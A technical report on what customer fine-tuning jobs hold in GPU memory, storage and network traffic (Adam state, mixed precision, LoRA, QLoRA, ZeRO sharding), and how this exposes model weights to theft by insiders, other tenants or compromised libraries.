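# What customer fine-tuning jobs hold in memory and storage, and how exposed it leaves model weights

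## Fine-tuning jobs, model weights and the machines they run on

Fine-tuning takes a language model that a developer has already trained, called the base model, and trains it a little further on examples that suit a particular task. Several companies sell this as a service. The customer supplies the examples, and the company runs the training and lets the customer use the result. Full fine-tuning may change every number in the base model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the base model frozen and trains only a small set of added matrices, called an adapter. With either method, the training machines need a complete working copy of the base model while the job runs, along with a good deal of data that a machine answering users' questions never needs.

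### Weights and why a copy matters

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large collection of numbers. The program, or architecture, determines which multiplications happen in which order. The numbers, called weights or parameters, are set during training and hold what the model has learned. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the tokens through many layers of multiplications with the weights and produces a probability for every possible next token.

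*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, explains that weights are the part of a model most worth stealing because whoever has them can run it. Building a leading model from scratch takes data, expertise and computing power, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the finished weights needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also run the copy without the developer's monitoring or usage rules, and the developer can't recall it. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model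 in early 2024.

### Serving and training

Running a model for users is called serving, or inference. A server loads the weights from storage into the memory of its GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, and then reads them without changing them. According to Together AI, a company that hosts open models, most of a GPU's work during serving is reading weights from memory and multiplying them with inputs.

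Training repeats a three-part step many times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples and assigns a probability to each token that actually came next. The loss measures how far off these predictions were. For a single token it is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token, so the loss is about 0.1 when *p* = 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* = 0.1. Customer jobs often compute the loss on only part of the text. Fireworks AI, which sells training on its own GPUs, gives prompt tokens a loss weight of zero and response tokens a loss weight of one, so the job trains the model only on the responses.

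The backward pass then works back through the layers and computes a gradient for each trainable weight, a number that says how a small change in that weight would change the loss. Finally, the optimizer updates the weights. The simplest rule is

*w*_new = *w*_old − η × *g*

where *g* is the gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Practical optimizers also keep running statistics about past gradients. The trainable weights are therefore different after every step, and a provider has to save them from time to time or lose the work when a machine fails.

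### Number formats

The memory a model takes up depends on how many bits the computer uses to store each weight. Red Hat's *LLM quantization guide* (2026) calculates this for Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta with 109 billion parameters. The table adds a 32-bit figure calculated the same way.

| Format | Bytes per parameter | Weights of a 109-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float (fp32) | 4 | about 436 GB |
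| 16-bit float (bf16 or fp16) | 2 | about 220 GB |
| 8-bit (fp8 or int8) | 1 | about 109 GB |
| 4-bit (fp4 or int4) | 0.5 | about 55 GB |

The weights need three 80 GB GPUs in bf16 but only one in a 4-bit format, so providers have a clear incentive to shrink them. Red Hat says that almost every language model in production runs in a reduced-precision format. It maintains software for the conversion and so has an interest in making this claim, but other providers describe much the same practice. Together AI serves many of its models in 8-bit or 4-bit form and says that providers almost never use fp32 for inference. In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released a 4-bit version of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, for users including inference providers.

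The conversion, known as quantization, is a form of rounding. In an example from Together AI, a layer's weights run from about −1.5 to +1.5 and the scale factor is 0.2. The software divides each weight by 0.2, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores that number in four bits. Weights of 0.53 and 0.61 both become 3, and multiplying back gives 0.6 for each, so the difference between them is lost. This loss has surprisingly little effect on quality. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) describes more than 500,000 evaluations that Kurtic and colleagues ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The 8-bit float format caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and the 8-bit integer format reduced accuracy by 1 to 3 percent.

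Training tolerates rounding much less well. In the example above, rounding would erase an update that moves a weight from 0.530 to 0.531, and a run consists of thousands of updates of about that size. Training jobs therefore usually keep the weights they are changing in 32 bits, even when the arithmetic runs in bf16. Some newer models, however, are trained in lower-precision formats. Together AI notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model directly in an 8-bit format and V4 in a 4-bit one, so serving them in those formats involves no later rounding.

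### A customer's job from upload to result

Two kinds of service are common. In the more closed kind, the customer sends a file and gets back the name of a model. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes this process. The customer uploads a text file of at least ten example conversations, each ending with the answer that the model should learn to give. The customer then picks a base model and a training method and creates the job, which OpenAI's software runs. The guide's sample job, on the small model GPT-4.1 nano, covers 1,700 tokens and finishes about 15 minutes after the customer creates it. OpenAI keeps the weights and gives the customer an identifier beginning with "ft:" to use in ordinary requests. OpenAI also saves a checkpoint after each pass through the data and keeps the last three, which the customer can call by name too.

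OpenAI is closing this service. It stopped accepting organizations new to fine-tuning in May 2026 and will stop taking new self-serve jobs from all customers on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4.1 is January 14, 2027.

The other kind of service gives the customer control of the training loop while the provider keeps control of the machines. With Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, for example, the customer writes a short program that runs on a computer without a GPU. A call to `forward_backward` sends in data and accumulates gradients on Thinking Machines' GPUs, a call to `optim_step` applies the update, and other calls generate text or save the training state. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, on open-weight models of one billion to more than a trillion parameters, and customers can download the adapters they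 train.

Fireworks AI's training API works similarly and lets customers write their own loss functions. When they do, the GPUs return the log-probability of each token, the customer's program computes the loss and its gradient with respect to those log-probabilities, and the GPUs then run the backward pass through the model. The customer's computer therefore handles gradients with respect to the model's outputs, but gradients with respect to the weights stay on the GPUs.

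Customers don't need an account on the host, the machine that does the training, in any of these services, and some providers expressly rule it out. AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* says customers who tune Nova, Amazon's own family of closed models, can't log in to the training instance even to look at memory statistics, "due to security controls in place".

### Who could reach a job's training state

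Even when customers are kept off the host, several parties might still reach the weights, gradients, optimizer statistics or checkpoints of a running job. One is another customer of the same service, or tenant. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* describes a pool of machines that runs forward, backward and optimizer operations in lockstep for several LoRA models at once, often from different users. No tenant can log in to the pool, but the same software handles every tenant's data and requests, and a flaw in it could expose one tenant's work to another.

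The provider's own staff have more direct access, because someone has to repair failed jobs and update the trainers. That person's account may give access to much more than a single job, and an outsider who steals its credentials gets the same access. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant one.

The cloud operator may be a different company from the model's owner. Amazon Bedrock, for instance, offers models from several developers. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that AWS sets up a separate deployment account for each developer's models and that the developers can't access these accounts. This prevents developers from reading customers' prompts, but it also means they have to trust AWS with the weights. Tuning creates more copies of the weights, since AWS makes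 a private copy of the model for each customer who tunes one, according to its *Design AI responsibly with built-in safety and guardrails*.

An attacker who compromises the training software doesn't need an account. A training job loads many libraries, including a lot of code that the provider didn't write, and some of that code runs in the same process that holds the weights. A malicious update to a library in that process could read the weights directly.

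In the last arrangement, which AWS offers with Nova, the customer administers the cluster, an exception to the rule about logging in. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* describes a program that gives customers early checkpoints of Nova models to train further. Customers who use HyperPod, AWS's service for large training clusters, create the cluster themselves and add what AWS calls a restricted instance group. The customer runs and pays for the cluster, but according to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, AWS manages both the storage that holds the resulting checkpoints and their encryption keys. The customer can use the checkpoints for evaluation or for serving through Bedrock.

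### RAND's catalogue of attacks and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* is the usual reference for threats of this kind. RAND used interviews with 32 experts and published cases to list 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories, including stolen credentials, supply chain attacks, physical access and the recruitment of insiders. It also defined five security levels by the attacks each should stop: those by amateurs at level 1, most professional opportunists at level 2, criminal syndicates and insiders at level 3, leading state hacking groups in their standard operations at level 4, and the most capable states in their top-priority operations at level 5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme from weights to the methods and know-how behind them.

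RAND mentions customer fine-tuning only briefly, as part of offering a model to the public through an API. Some of its advice is harder to follow in training than in serving. From level 3 upward, it recommends that the code that touches the weights offer only simple forms of access and include as little outside software as possible. Training code has to read and rewrite every trainable weight at each step, and it usually relies on a large stack of outside libraries. RAND also lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as an attack route, and training routinely produces copies.

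### Closed and open-weight base models

The harm from a theft depends mostly on whether the base model's weights are secret. OpenAI and Amazon keep the weights of their GPT and Nova models secret, so a leak from a training machine would expose the developer's main asset, whichever customer's job was running. LoRA jobs carry the same risk, because the frozen base model must be in GPU memory while the adapter trains. The adapter alone is of little use to a thief who doesn't have the base model.

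Anyone can download an open-weight base model, such as those on Tinker. RAND leaves such models out of its analysis, reasoning that securing particular copies of a public model has no value. That is true of the base model but not of what the customer has made from it. Someone who steals an adapter can add it to the free base model and have the customer's finished product. After full fine-tuning, the product is a complete new set of weights. RAND also assumes that the size of frontier models, which can run to terabytes, makes their theft easier to notice, but a small adapter lacks that protection.

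The training data are at risk with either kind of base model. OpenAI advises customers to build their examples from historical records, expert answers and logged conversations. For a hospital or a bank, this data could be more sensitive than the fine-tuned model.

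## What training keeps in memory: full fine-tuning and LoRA compared

A server that answers users' questions keeps one copy of the weights in GPU memory, often at one byte per parameter. Full fine-tuning with the usual settings takes 16 bytes per parameter. A LoRA job also needs about 16 bytes for each parameter it trains, but an adapter may have less than one percent as many parameters as the base model, and the frozen base takes two bytes per parameter or less. Trained parameters take more memory because of how the optimizer works and how coarsely 16-bit formats round.

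### Adam and its two moments

The simplest update rule, learning rate times gradient, uses each gradient once and discards it. Most language-model jobs use Adam or its close relative AdamW, which Red Hat calls the most common optimizer for language models. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for every trainable weight. At step *t*, with gradient *g*ₜ, the optimizer computes

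*m*ₜ = β₁ *m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) *g*ₜ

*v*ₜ = β₂ *v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) *g*ₜ²

*w*ₜ = *w*ₜ₋₁ − η × *m̂*ₜ / (√*v̂*ₜ + ε)

The first moment, *m*, is a running mean of the gradients, and the second moment, *v*, is a running mean of their squares. Kingma and Ba suggest β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so *m* mostly reflects the last ten or so steps and *v* the last thousand. Both start at zero, and the hats mark the values corrected for that: *m̂*ₜ = *m*ₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and *v̂*ₜ = *v*ₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ). The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

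Suppose a weight's first gradient is 0.01. Then *m* is 0.001 and *v* is 0.0000001, the corrected values are 0.01 and 0.0001, and the ratio in the last formula is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, so the weight moves by the learning rate η. A gradient a hundred times larger would give the same step, because the scale cancels. If later gradients alternate between +0.01 and −0.01, *m* shrinks while *v* stays where it is, and the steps fall to about a twentieth of η. Adam therefore takes much smaller steps for weights whose gradients conflict than for weights whose gradients agree. This depends on past gradients, which can't be recovered from the weights alone, so the job has to hold *m* and *v* for every trainable weight from one step to the next. AdamW, which also shrinks each weight slightly at every step, stores the same two moments.

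Kingma and Ba also show that the step is roughly bounded by η. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, fully fine-tuned models of 3 and 8 billion parameters with η = 0.00002, a typical value for such jobs. At that setting, no weight changes by much more than 0.00002 per step.

### Why the job keeps a 32-bit copy

GPUs do 16-bit arithmetic much faster than 32-bit, so training jobs run the forward and backward passes in 16 bits. The bf16 format has seven bits for the digits of a number, which gives a relative precision of about 0.8 percent, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bf16 values are 1/256, or about 0.0039, apart.

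Adding an update of 0.00002 to a weight of 0.53125, which bf16 can represent exactly, should give 0.53127. The nearest bf16 value is still 0.53125, so the update is lost. The next update starts from the same value and is lost too. After 1,000 such updates in the same direction, the weight should be 0.55125, but it is still 0.53125.

In 32 bits, neighbouring values in this range are only about 0.00000006 apart, so each update registers. A job can then keep the weight in 32 bits and round it to bf16 only for the passes. The rounded copy stays at 0.53125 for 97 steps and jumps to 0.53516 at the 98th. After 1,000 steps the 32-bit copy holds 0.55125 and the rounded copy 0.55078, which is close enough for the arithmetic. The 32-bit copy is the master copy, and one training step runs as follows:

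1. The software rounds the master weights to 16 bits to make the working weights.
2. The forward pass uses the working weights to compute the loss.
3. The backward pass computes 16-bit gradients.
4. The optimizer updates the two moments and the master weights in 32 bits.

This method, mixed-precision training, goes back to *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Baidu and NVIDIA. The paper describes two ways an update can vanish in fp16. An update smaller than 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) is too small for fp16 to represent, and about 5 percent of the gradients in the paper's Mandarin speech model were below that size even before the learning rate shrank them further. A larger update can still vanish when added to a weight more than about 2,048 times its size, because fp16 has only ten bits for digits. By the same reasoning, the limit for bf16 is about 256,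 and the weight in the example above is more than 26,000 times the size of the update.

Narang and colleagues tested 32-bit master weights by training the speech model for 20 passes over 800 hours of recordings. The model matched one trained entirely in 32 bits when they kept the master weights, but lost 80 percent of its accuracy in relative terms when they didn't. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) also reports that the mixed-precision settings of NVIDIA's Apex library typically reach the same loss as 32-bit training.

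Fp16 can't represent very small gradients, so the software also multiplies the loss by a constant before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same constant afterwards. One of the 2017 networks, an object detector, failed to train until Narang and colleagues scaled its loss by eight. Bf16 has the same exponent range as fp32, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and can do without the scaling. It still needs the master copy, because its values are coarsely spaced despite the wide range.

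### Sixteen bytes per parameter

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) adds up what mixed-precision Adam keeps in memory for each parameter. The table applies that total to a model with 70 billion parameters.

| What the job holds | Format | Bytes per parameter | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients | 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
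| Master weights | 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| First moment | 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Second moment | 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | | 16 | 1,120 GB |

A server that runs the same model in an 8-bit format needs 70 GB for the weights, one-sixteenth of the training total. One-eighth of the training memory holds the weights that the GPUs multiply with, and three-quarters holds 32-bit numbers that only the optimizer uses.

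The full 1,120 GB would exactly fill fourteen 80 GB GPUs. GPUs usually come eight to a server, so the job takes two servers, which leaves 160 GB spare. The job needs that space for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that it must keep for the backward pass. *The Memory Equation*, a chapter of an online textbook, puts the number of activation values per token in each layer at about eleven times the model's width. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, that comes to 14 MB per token in bf16, or about 30 GB for one example of 2,048 tokens. Processing five such examples at once would use nearly all of the spare memory.

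Most jobs reduce activation memory by saving only some of the activations and recomputing the rest. This is called activation checkpointing and is unrelated to saved checkpoints. In Rajbhandari and colleagues' example of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, it cuts activations from 60 GB to about 8 GB for a third more computation. Narang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that activations dominated training memory, but as models grew, weights, gradients and optimizer state came to take up more memory.

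Red Hat's fine-tuning software also uses 16 bytes per parameter, but divides them differently. By default it keeps everything in 32 bits, with no separate working copy, so each parameter takes four bytes for its weight, four for its gradient and eight for the optimizer's moments. Red Hat's estimator gives a total of about 56 GB for a small model, Granite 3.3 2B, on two GPUs. Weights, gradients and moments make up two-thirds of that, and activations, outputs and overhead make up the rest.

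No GPU has to hold all of this. *ZeRO* is named after a method that splits the moments, gradients and weights among the GPUs. With 64 GPUs, each holds one sixty-fourth, and the pieces cross the network during every step. Dennis and colleagues needed this method even for their 8-billion-parameter model, which takes 128 GB by the 16-byte rule. That wouldn't fit on one 80 GB GPU, so they spread it over eight.

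### Smaller totals, and state in other places

Sixteen bytes is the conventional figure, and there are several ways to go below it.

| Variant | Working weights | Gradients | Master weights | Moments | Total | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision with Adam | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| 8-bit working weights and gradients | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 980 GB |
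| Muon | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 840 GB |
| Adam with 8-bit moments | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 700 GB |
| Everything in bf16 | 2 | 2 | none | 4 | 8 | 560 GB |
| Bf16 weights, 8-bit moments | 2 | 2 | none | 2 | 6 | 420 GB |

The 8-bit and 4-bit training formats of the last two years save less memory than their names suggest. They shrink the working weights, and sometimes the gradients, but the master copy still needs enough precision to register small updates, and the optimizer's moments stay the same size. A 4-bit working copy saves only half a byte more per parameter than an 8-bit one.

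Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole and keeps one running average instead of Adam's two. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on four datasets from customers of Baseten, the model-hosting company where they work. Muon reached a slightly lower loss on all four, but the tuned models' answers were about equal in quality.

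Some jobs keep no master copy. Mohammadi's *Memory Optimization Overview*, part of the documentation for the fine-tuning library torchtune, gives bf16 as the default for both weights and optimizer state, and torchtune doesn't support the mixed scheme. Such jobs can still make some progress despite the vanishing updates, because bf16 values are closer together near zero. At a learning rate of 0.00002, a full-size update still changes any weight smaller than about 0.008, but larger weights get stuck. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* finds that bf16 alone often works for short supervised jobs with a large learning rate, but calls 32-bit master weights essential for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers.

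A measurement in *What Broke & Why* (2026) helps explain the exception. After a reinforcement learning run with full fine-tuning, no weight had moved by more than 1 percent of the standard deviation of the base model's weights. For a weight of typical size, that is about one bf16 step or less.

Combining bf16 weights with 8-bit moments uses the least memory of the options in the table. Dennis and colleagues used this combination to train their 3-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory. The job needs about 19 GB at six bytes per parameter, compared with 50 GB under the 16-byte rule. Torchtune can also update each layer as soon as the backward pass reaches it, so that a full set of gradients never exists at once. This saves up to two more bytes per parameter but rules out adding up gradients over several batches. Even at six bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter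 model needs six 80 GB GPUs, most of a node, before counting activations.

Offloading moves part of this data out of GPU memory without reducing the total. Systems such as ZeRO-Offload keep the master weights and moments in the host's memory, and ZeRO-Infinity can put them on solid-state drives. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 840 GB of 32-bit numbers outside the GPUs. Moving them back and forth takes time, up to half of all training time in early systems, according to Rajbhandari and colleagues. A protection that covers only GPU memory doesn't cover the offloaded data.

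Providers do use less than 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter at large scale. Fireworks AI's *Own Your AI* reports full fine-tuning of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with one trillion parameters, on 64 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Each B200 has 192 GB, so the cluster holds about 12.3 TB, or 12 bytes per parameter. The 16-byte rule would require 16 TB before activations, or at least 84 of these GPUs. Fireworks mentions an 8-bit format for part of the computation, but even keeping all working weights and gradients in 8 bits would only reduce the total to 14 TB. The job must also use an optimizer that needs less memory, smaller master weights or offloading, and Fireworks doesn't say which. Sixteen bytes is therefore a fair estimate for an ordinary job, but it can overstate what a carefully engineered one keeps on its GPUs by a quarter or more.

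### LoRA's training state

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each weight matrix *W* as it is and learning a correction to it. During training the model computes with

*W*′ = *W* + (α / *r*) × *BA*

where *A* has *r* rows and as many columns as *W* has inputs, *B* has *r* columns and as many rows as *W* has outputs, and α is a fixed scaling constant. The number *r*, the rank, is small, usually between 8 and 128. *B* starts at zero, so the job begins with exactly the base model. The two matrices together contain *r* × (*d*_in + *d*_out) trainable numbers, against *d*_in × *d*_out in *W*. For a square matrix of width 8,192 and a rank of 16, that is 262,144 numbers instead of 67 million.

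Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, a width of 8,192, and an inner width of 28,672 in the feed-forward part of each layer, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). The key and value attention matrices have only 1,024 outputs each because the model uses 8 key/value heads of 128 numbers each, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) specifies. Across the whole model, a rank-16 adapter on every large matrix has the following parameters.

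| Matrices in each layer | *d*_in + *d*_out | Parameters at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output (2) | 16,384 each | 524,288 |
| Key and value (2) | 9,216 each | 294,912 |
| Feed-forward (3) | 36,864 each | 1,769,472 |
| One layer | 161,792 | 2,588,672 |
| All 80 layers | | 207,093,760 |

The adapter has about 207 million parameters, 0.3 percent of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, its working weights, gradients, master weights and optimizer moments take up 3.3 GB. Red Hat assumes 16-bit numbers throughout for LoRA, which halves this figure. The frozen base model takes up another 140 GB in bf16. The whole job needs about 143 GB before activations, which fits tightly on two 80 GB GPUs. Full fine-tuning would need fourteen.

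LoRA doesn't update the base weights, so it needs no master weights or optimizer moments for them. It also needs no gradients for them, even though the backward pass still runs through every layer. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by Thinking Machines, divides the work on one weight matrix *W* into three multiplications of equal size. The forward pass multiplies the input by *W*, and the backward pass multiplies by *W* again to carry the gradient back to earlier layers. Full fine-tuning then does a third multiplication to get the gradient for *W* itself. LoRA skips this step, so it never holds a gradient for the base weights in memory and does slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning.

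Activations stay in memory under LoRA, as the engineer and author Sebastian Raschka points out, because the gradient still has to travel through the whole network to reach the adapters in its early layers. The frozen base model also stays in memory, which limits the total saving. Hu and colleagues found that on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 but GPU memory only by a factor of three.

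Adapters can be large when the model is a mixture of experts, as many recent models are. In these models, each token uses only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. O'Neill and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on every expert of one such model, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next. Together the adapters had about 8.9 billion parameters, more than many complete models. At 16 bytes per parameter, they would take 142 GB, nearly as much as the frozen base in bf16. Thinking Machines avoids this by dividing the rank by the number of experts each token uses, which was eight in its tests.

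### QLoRA and merged models

Since the optimizer never changes the base weights, the job can round them to as few bits as an inference server would. *QLoRA* (2023) introduced a way to store them in 4 bits each. Its number format, NF4, spaces its 16 possible values so that about equally many normally distributed weights round to each. A second technique compresses the scale factors needed for the rounding, which saves about 0.37 bits per parameter according to *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026). On a 70-billion-parameter model, that is 3.2 GB, about as much as the entire training state of the rank-16 adapter. The base shrinks to roughly 35 GB, the adapter stays in bf16, and the job fits on one 80 GB GPU.

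The more precise base model may also be on the machine. Red Hat warns that its software has to load the unrounded model onto the GPU before converting it, which can take more memory than the training itself. During training, torchtune converts the 4-bit numbers back to a higher-precision format for each forward pass, but this doesn't restore the digits lost in rounding.

After training, the provider can keep the adapter separate or merge it, computing *W* + (α / *r*) × *BA* for every matrix and saving the result. Raschka notes that separate adapters let one server handle several tasks with a single copy of the base model, while merging removes a little computation but produces a new combined checkpoint. For Llama 3.1 70B, the separate adapter is about 400 MB in bf16, and the merged model is 140 GB. If the base model is closed, the merged file is another full-size copy of the developer's secret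 weights, changed only slightly. *What Broke & Why* found that LoRA left the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back bit-for-bit identical to the base model's, and that it changed the weights overall about a seventh as much as full fine-tuning did.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Providers would have little reason to run full fine-tuning if LoRA always produced equally good models. *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) makes the best-known case that it usually does. Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 on two public datasets, one of instructions and one of reasoning problems, and searched for the best learning rate for each setting. On small and medium-sized datasets, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning reached about the same loss after the same number of examples. LoRA fell behind when the dataset held more information than the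 adapter could store, when batches were large, and when the adapters covered only the attention matrices. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines cites research in which models stored about two bits per parameter, and estimates that ordinary training text contains at most about one bit of information per token. At those rates, the rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 70B could hold the information in roughly 400 million tokens, more text than most customers have. The two-bit figure comes from artificial datasets and very long training, so a real adapter will probably hold less.

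Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity because each attempt at a problem gets only one score, which Thinking Machines counts as about one bit. A run of 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yields about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has three million parameters. In the company's experiments on mathematics problems, rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning.

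Thinking Machines sells LoRA training and not full fine-tuning, so tests by others are useful. Baseten (2025) tuned a model to write clinical notes and found that adapters of rank 8 and above kept up with full fine-tuning for up to 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind. A larger Baseten study by O'Neill and colleagues used nine models and 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. Full fine-tuning had the same or a lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98 percent of the improvement. The two methods also performed similarly in trials on a model with 235 billion parameters. However, the best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times that for full fine-tuning, so the tenfold rule can be off by a factor of three.

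Dennis and colleagues found a much larger gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA when they trained models to follow written procedures, such as booking a trip or handling an insurance claim, with branches that depend on what the customer says. Another language model graded 200 simulated conversations per method on a five-point scale. On the travel procedure, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 for completing the task correctly, and LoRA scored between 2.10 and 2.54, with the lowest score at the highest rank. On the 55-step insurance procedure, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 and LoRA at rank 128 scored 2.10. The LoRA models nearly always reached the end of the conversation, but they skipped decisions or missed required information. A second grading model also scored full fine-tuning higher, but by smaller margins.

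They attribute this to the structure of the change that full fine-tuning makes to the weights. Even the best possible rank-128 approximation captures only 43 to 51 percent of that change, measured by the sum of squared differences. This evidence is limited because it describes only the solution that full fine-tuning found, and a low-rank solution that works as well might still exist. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, so LoRA doesn't need to imitate the full update to succeed.

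The more serious doubt is that Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA, ten times the full fine-tuning rate. They argued that others wouldn't help because the adapter had already begun to overfit. Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT* shows how misleading a single rate can be. On a task that required tracing short computer programs exactly, full fine-tuning at first led LoRA by 31 points. After Fireworks tuned the learning rates, LoRA got 475 of 480 traces right and full fine-tuning got 474. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports the same pattern on a smaller scale, in a test that classified prompts as safe or unsafe. Better learning rates turned an inconclusive comparison into a statistical tie, with 84.45 percent for LoRA and 84.07 percent for full fine-tuning.

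The rank-32 adapter had a lower loss on unseen conversations than the fully tuned model, 0.81 against 0.89, but still behaved worse on every criterion, which is harder to dismiss than the other findings on procedures. Thinking Machines compared its supervised runs by loss alone. O'Neill and colleagues checked loss against graded quality and found that it ranks runs correctly when they share a model, dataset and recipe, but a LoRA run and a full run arguably follow different recipes. The near-ties in loss may therefore be weak evidence about jobs that teach a model to follow long procedures. Repeating the procedure tests with a proper search over learning rates would settle more than another comparison of losses.

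Fireworks, which sells both methods, found that the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning had different causes in different tasks, even on a single 9-billion-parameter model. In a chip-layout puzzle, ten times more varied data roughly doubled LoRA's success rate, and a higher learning rate then closed most of the remaining gap. Quadrupling the rank added one point in that puzzle and eight points in a task that assigned processor registers. When Fireworks trained one model on all three of its tasks within the budget of a single task, full fine-tuning still led by 4.29 points after all the tuning, though this result comes from one run.

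That last run used only 8.6 percent more GPU time than the best LoRA run. Serving the model is the larger expense, because a fully tuned model needs its own servers while many adapters can share one base model. A customer with a few thousand examples of one narrow task has little reason to pay for that. Customers with very large or varied datasets, or with complicated procedures to teach, are more likely to run the jobs that fill GPU memory with master weights and moments for an entire model.

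## How weights move during training: network traffic and saved checkpoints

An inference server loads the weights from storage once, when it starts. For a 70-billion-parameter model in bf16, that transfer is 140 GB. After that, the GPUs exchange intermediate results, and some systems pass caches of processed prompts between machines. The traffic leaving the cluster is mostly text, which takes about 4 MB per million tokens. A full fine-tuning job on the same model sends the weights between GPUs twice in every training step, writes them to storage repeatedly, and, in reinforcement learning, keeps sending new versions to other machines.

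### What 16 GPUs exchange in one step

The training state of this model is 1,120 GB, so the job needs two nodes with eight 80 GB GPUs each. ZeRO, the usual way of splitting the state, has three stages. ZeRO-1 divides the optimizer's moments among the GPUs, ZeRO-2 also divides the gradients, and ZeRO-3 divides the weights too. Under ZeRO-1 or ZeRO-2, each GPU would need 140 GB for the working weights alone, so this job has to use ZeRO-3. PyTorch, the library behind most training software, has its own version of ZeRO-3 called fully sharded data parallel, or FSDP.

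Each GPU permanently holds one-sixteenth of every layer, but it needs the whole layer to compute with it. *DMuon-2* (Liu, Chengze and colleagues, 2026) and *SS-HSDP* (2026) describe how PyTorch handles this:

1. Each GPU rounds its slice of a layer's master weights to bf16 and sends it to the other 15, so that all 16 briefly hold the complete layer. This exchange is an all-gather.
2. Each GPU runs the layer on its own examples and then discards the slices it received.
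3. In the backward pass the GPUs gather the layer again, and each computes a gradient for the whole layer.
4. The GPUs add up their gradients, and each keeps the sum only for its own slice. This exchange is a reduce-scatter.
5. When all layers are done, each GPU updates its slice of the master weights and moments, which takes no network traffic if the optimizer is Adam.

According to Liu and colleagues, each GPU receives 3 × (*N* − 1)/*N* × *P* of data per step, where *N* is the number of GPUs and *P* is the size of the model. For a 140 GB model on 16 GPUs, that is 394 GB per GPU and 6.3 TB in total. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (2026) points out that a common PyTorch setting sends the gradients in 32 bits, which doubles their volume.

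| 70-billion-parameter job on 16 GPUs with ZeRO-3 | Weights received per GPU | Gradients received per GPU | All GPUs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, bf16 gradients | 263 GB | 131 GB | 6.3 TB |
| Full fine-tuning, 32-bit gradients | 263 GB | 263 GB | 8.4 TB |
| Rank-16 LoRA, bf16 gradients | 263 GB | 0.4 GB | 4.2 TB |

The master weights and moments stay on their own GPUs throughout the step, but the bf16 weights sent over the network make up the complete model. Each of the two nodes stores half of the weights, yet a thief who controls either node receives all of them in every step.

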